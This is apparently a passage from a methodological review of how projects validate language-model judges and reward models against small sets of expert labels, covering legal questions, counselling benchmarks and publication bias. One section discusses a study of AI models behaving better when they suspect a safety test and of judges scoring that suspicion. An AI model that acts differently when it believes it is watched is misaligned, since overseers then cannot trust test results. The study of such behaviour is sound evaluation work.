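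Two sets of US legal questions provide a more independent test, because their correct answers don't come from language-model judges. On 500 questions about housing statutes, training raised accuracy from 54.2% to 70.4%. This gain is significant under McNemar's test regardless of how much the mistakes made before and after training overlap. Before training, the model answered "Yes" to almost every question. On 117 bar exam questions, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a gain of five questions. That would be significant only if the trained and untrained versions differed on six questions or fewer.

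### A judge chosen on 65 transcripts

Developers worry that an AI model may behave better when it suspects a safety test. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make simulated tests more realistic. They used 65 transcripts to choose a judge that would score how openly a model expresses this suspicion. A single author rated each transcript from 1 to 10.

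Ahlqvist and colleagues chose the average of two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each prompted to score only this one quality. Its rank correlation with the author's ratings was 0.80, with an interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Opus 5 alone reached 0.82, while GPT-5.4, prompted the same way, reached 0.25. The 65 labels were clearly enough to reject GPT-5.4 but too few to separate the average from Opus 5 alone, since the published interval for the difference, −0.060 to 0.015, includes zero. They preferred the average partly because its typical error was smaller (1.45 points versus 1.60) and partly because it relies less on one model's quirks.

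The rater saw the judges' scores and explanations while rating, although the judges' names were hidden and shuffled. People's ratings tend to move towards numbers they have just seen. This would favour the average of the judges' scores, which lies near the middle of the scores shown. Rating the transcripts before seeing any judge's score would have avoided this.

The choice of transcripts is another limitation. Of its 352 transcripts, the project rated only those on which at least one judge had detected some suspicion, leaving out seven in languages the rater couldn't assess. The ratings therefore can't be used to estimate how often every judge missed suspicion. Even if the rater had read 60 of the other 280 transcripts and found no suspicion, up to 4.9% of transcripts like these could still contain it.

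The project then used the same two judges to score whether each test had followed its instructions, but it had no human ratings of this. Good agreement on one quality doesn't establish that a judge can score another. The main finding about suspicion is safer because the human ratings support it directly. The author's ratings also showed less suspicion in the more realistic tests, in a comparison that counted unrated transcripts as free of suspicion.

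### Easier items and wider uses

Several of these projects measured agreement on items that were easier than the ones their judge or reward model would face. The unanimity rule removed the pairs on which family doctors disagreed, and the counselling benchmark planted a fault in every rejected answer. A team can avoid this by adding a random sample of ordinary items and reporting agreement on it separately. It should also report how many items it excludes, as Nagar and colleagues did. Their count of 156 dropped pairs lets readers work out that the 85.7% agreement might fall to 67% if those pairs were included.

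Some projects also relied on a small check for uses it didn't cover. The legal project described its result as better evaluation of grounded legal answers, although most of its test pairs concerned refusals. The safety-testing project applied its chosen judges to a second measure that it had not validated. In the counselling project, practitioners checked pairs, but the benchmark also contains 6,945 best-of-N sets with different rejected answers. Even 50 labels on the new use would reveal a large failure.

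Few people judged each item. The counselling project had three judges per item, the hospital project usually one or two, and the safety-testing project one. This is understandable because experts are expensive, but it makes each result depend on who the judges were. For example, replacing either of the two family doctors could have turned an apparent draw with GPT-5 into a clear win or loss.

### Projects that nobody reports

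Six case reports can't show how often a few hundred labels are enough. The projects differ in their fields, labels and measures, so a higher agreement rate in one doesn't show that its method was better. None of them compared its approach with the same project run on more labels. The reports also can't show how many similar projects failed and went unpublished.

Unpublished failures could mislead readers even if every published figure were measured correctly. Suppose 40 teams each test one reward model on 100 expert-labelled pairs, and every model truly agrees with the experts 70% of the time. If only teams that measure 75% or more publish, there would be about six or seven reports, with an average agreement rate of about 77%. Every published figure would be too high, even though each team tested a single candidate on fresh labels.

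The winner's curse applies to whole projects as well as to candidates. A team can correct for the number of candidates it tried, but readers of published reports can't make a similar correction because they don't know how many projects were abandoned. Registering projects before labelling starts would at least let readers see which ones never reported results.
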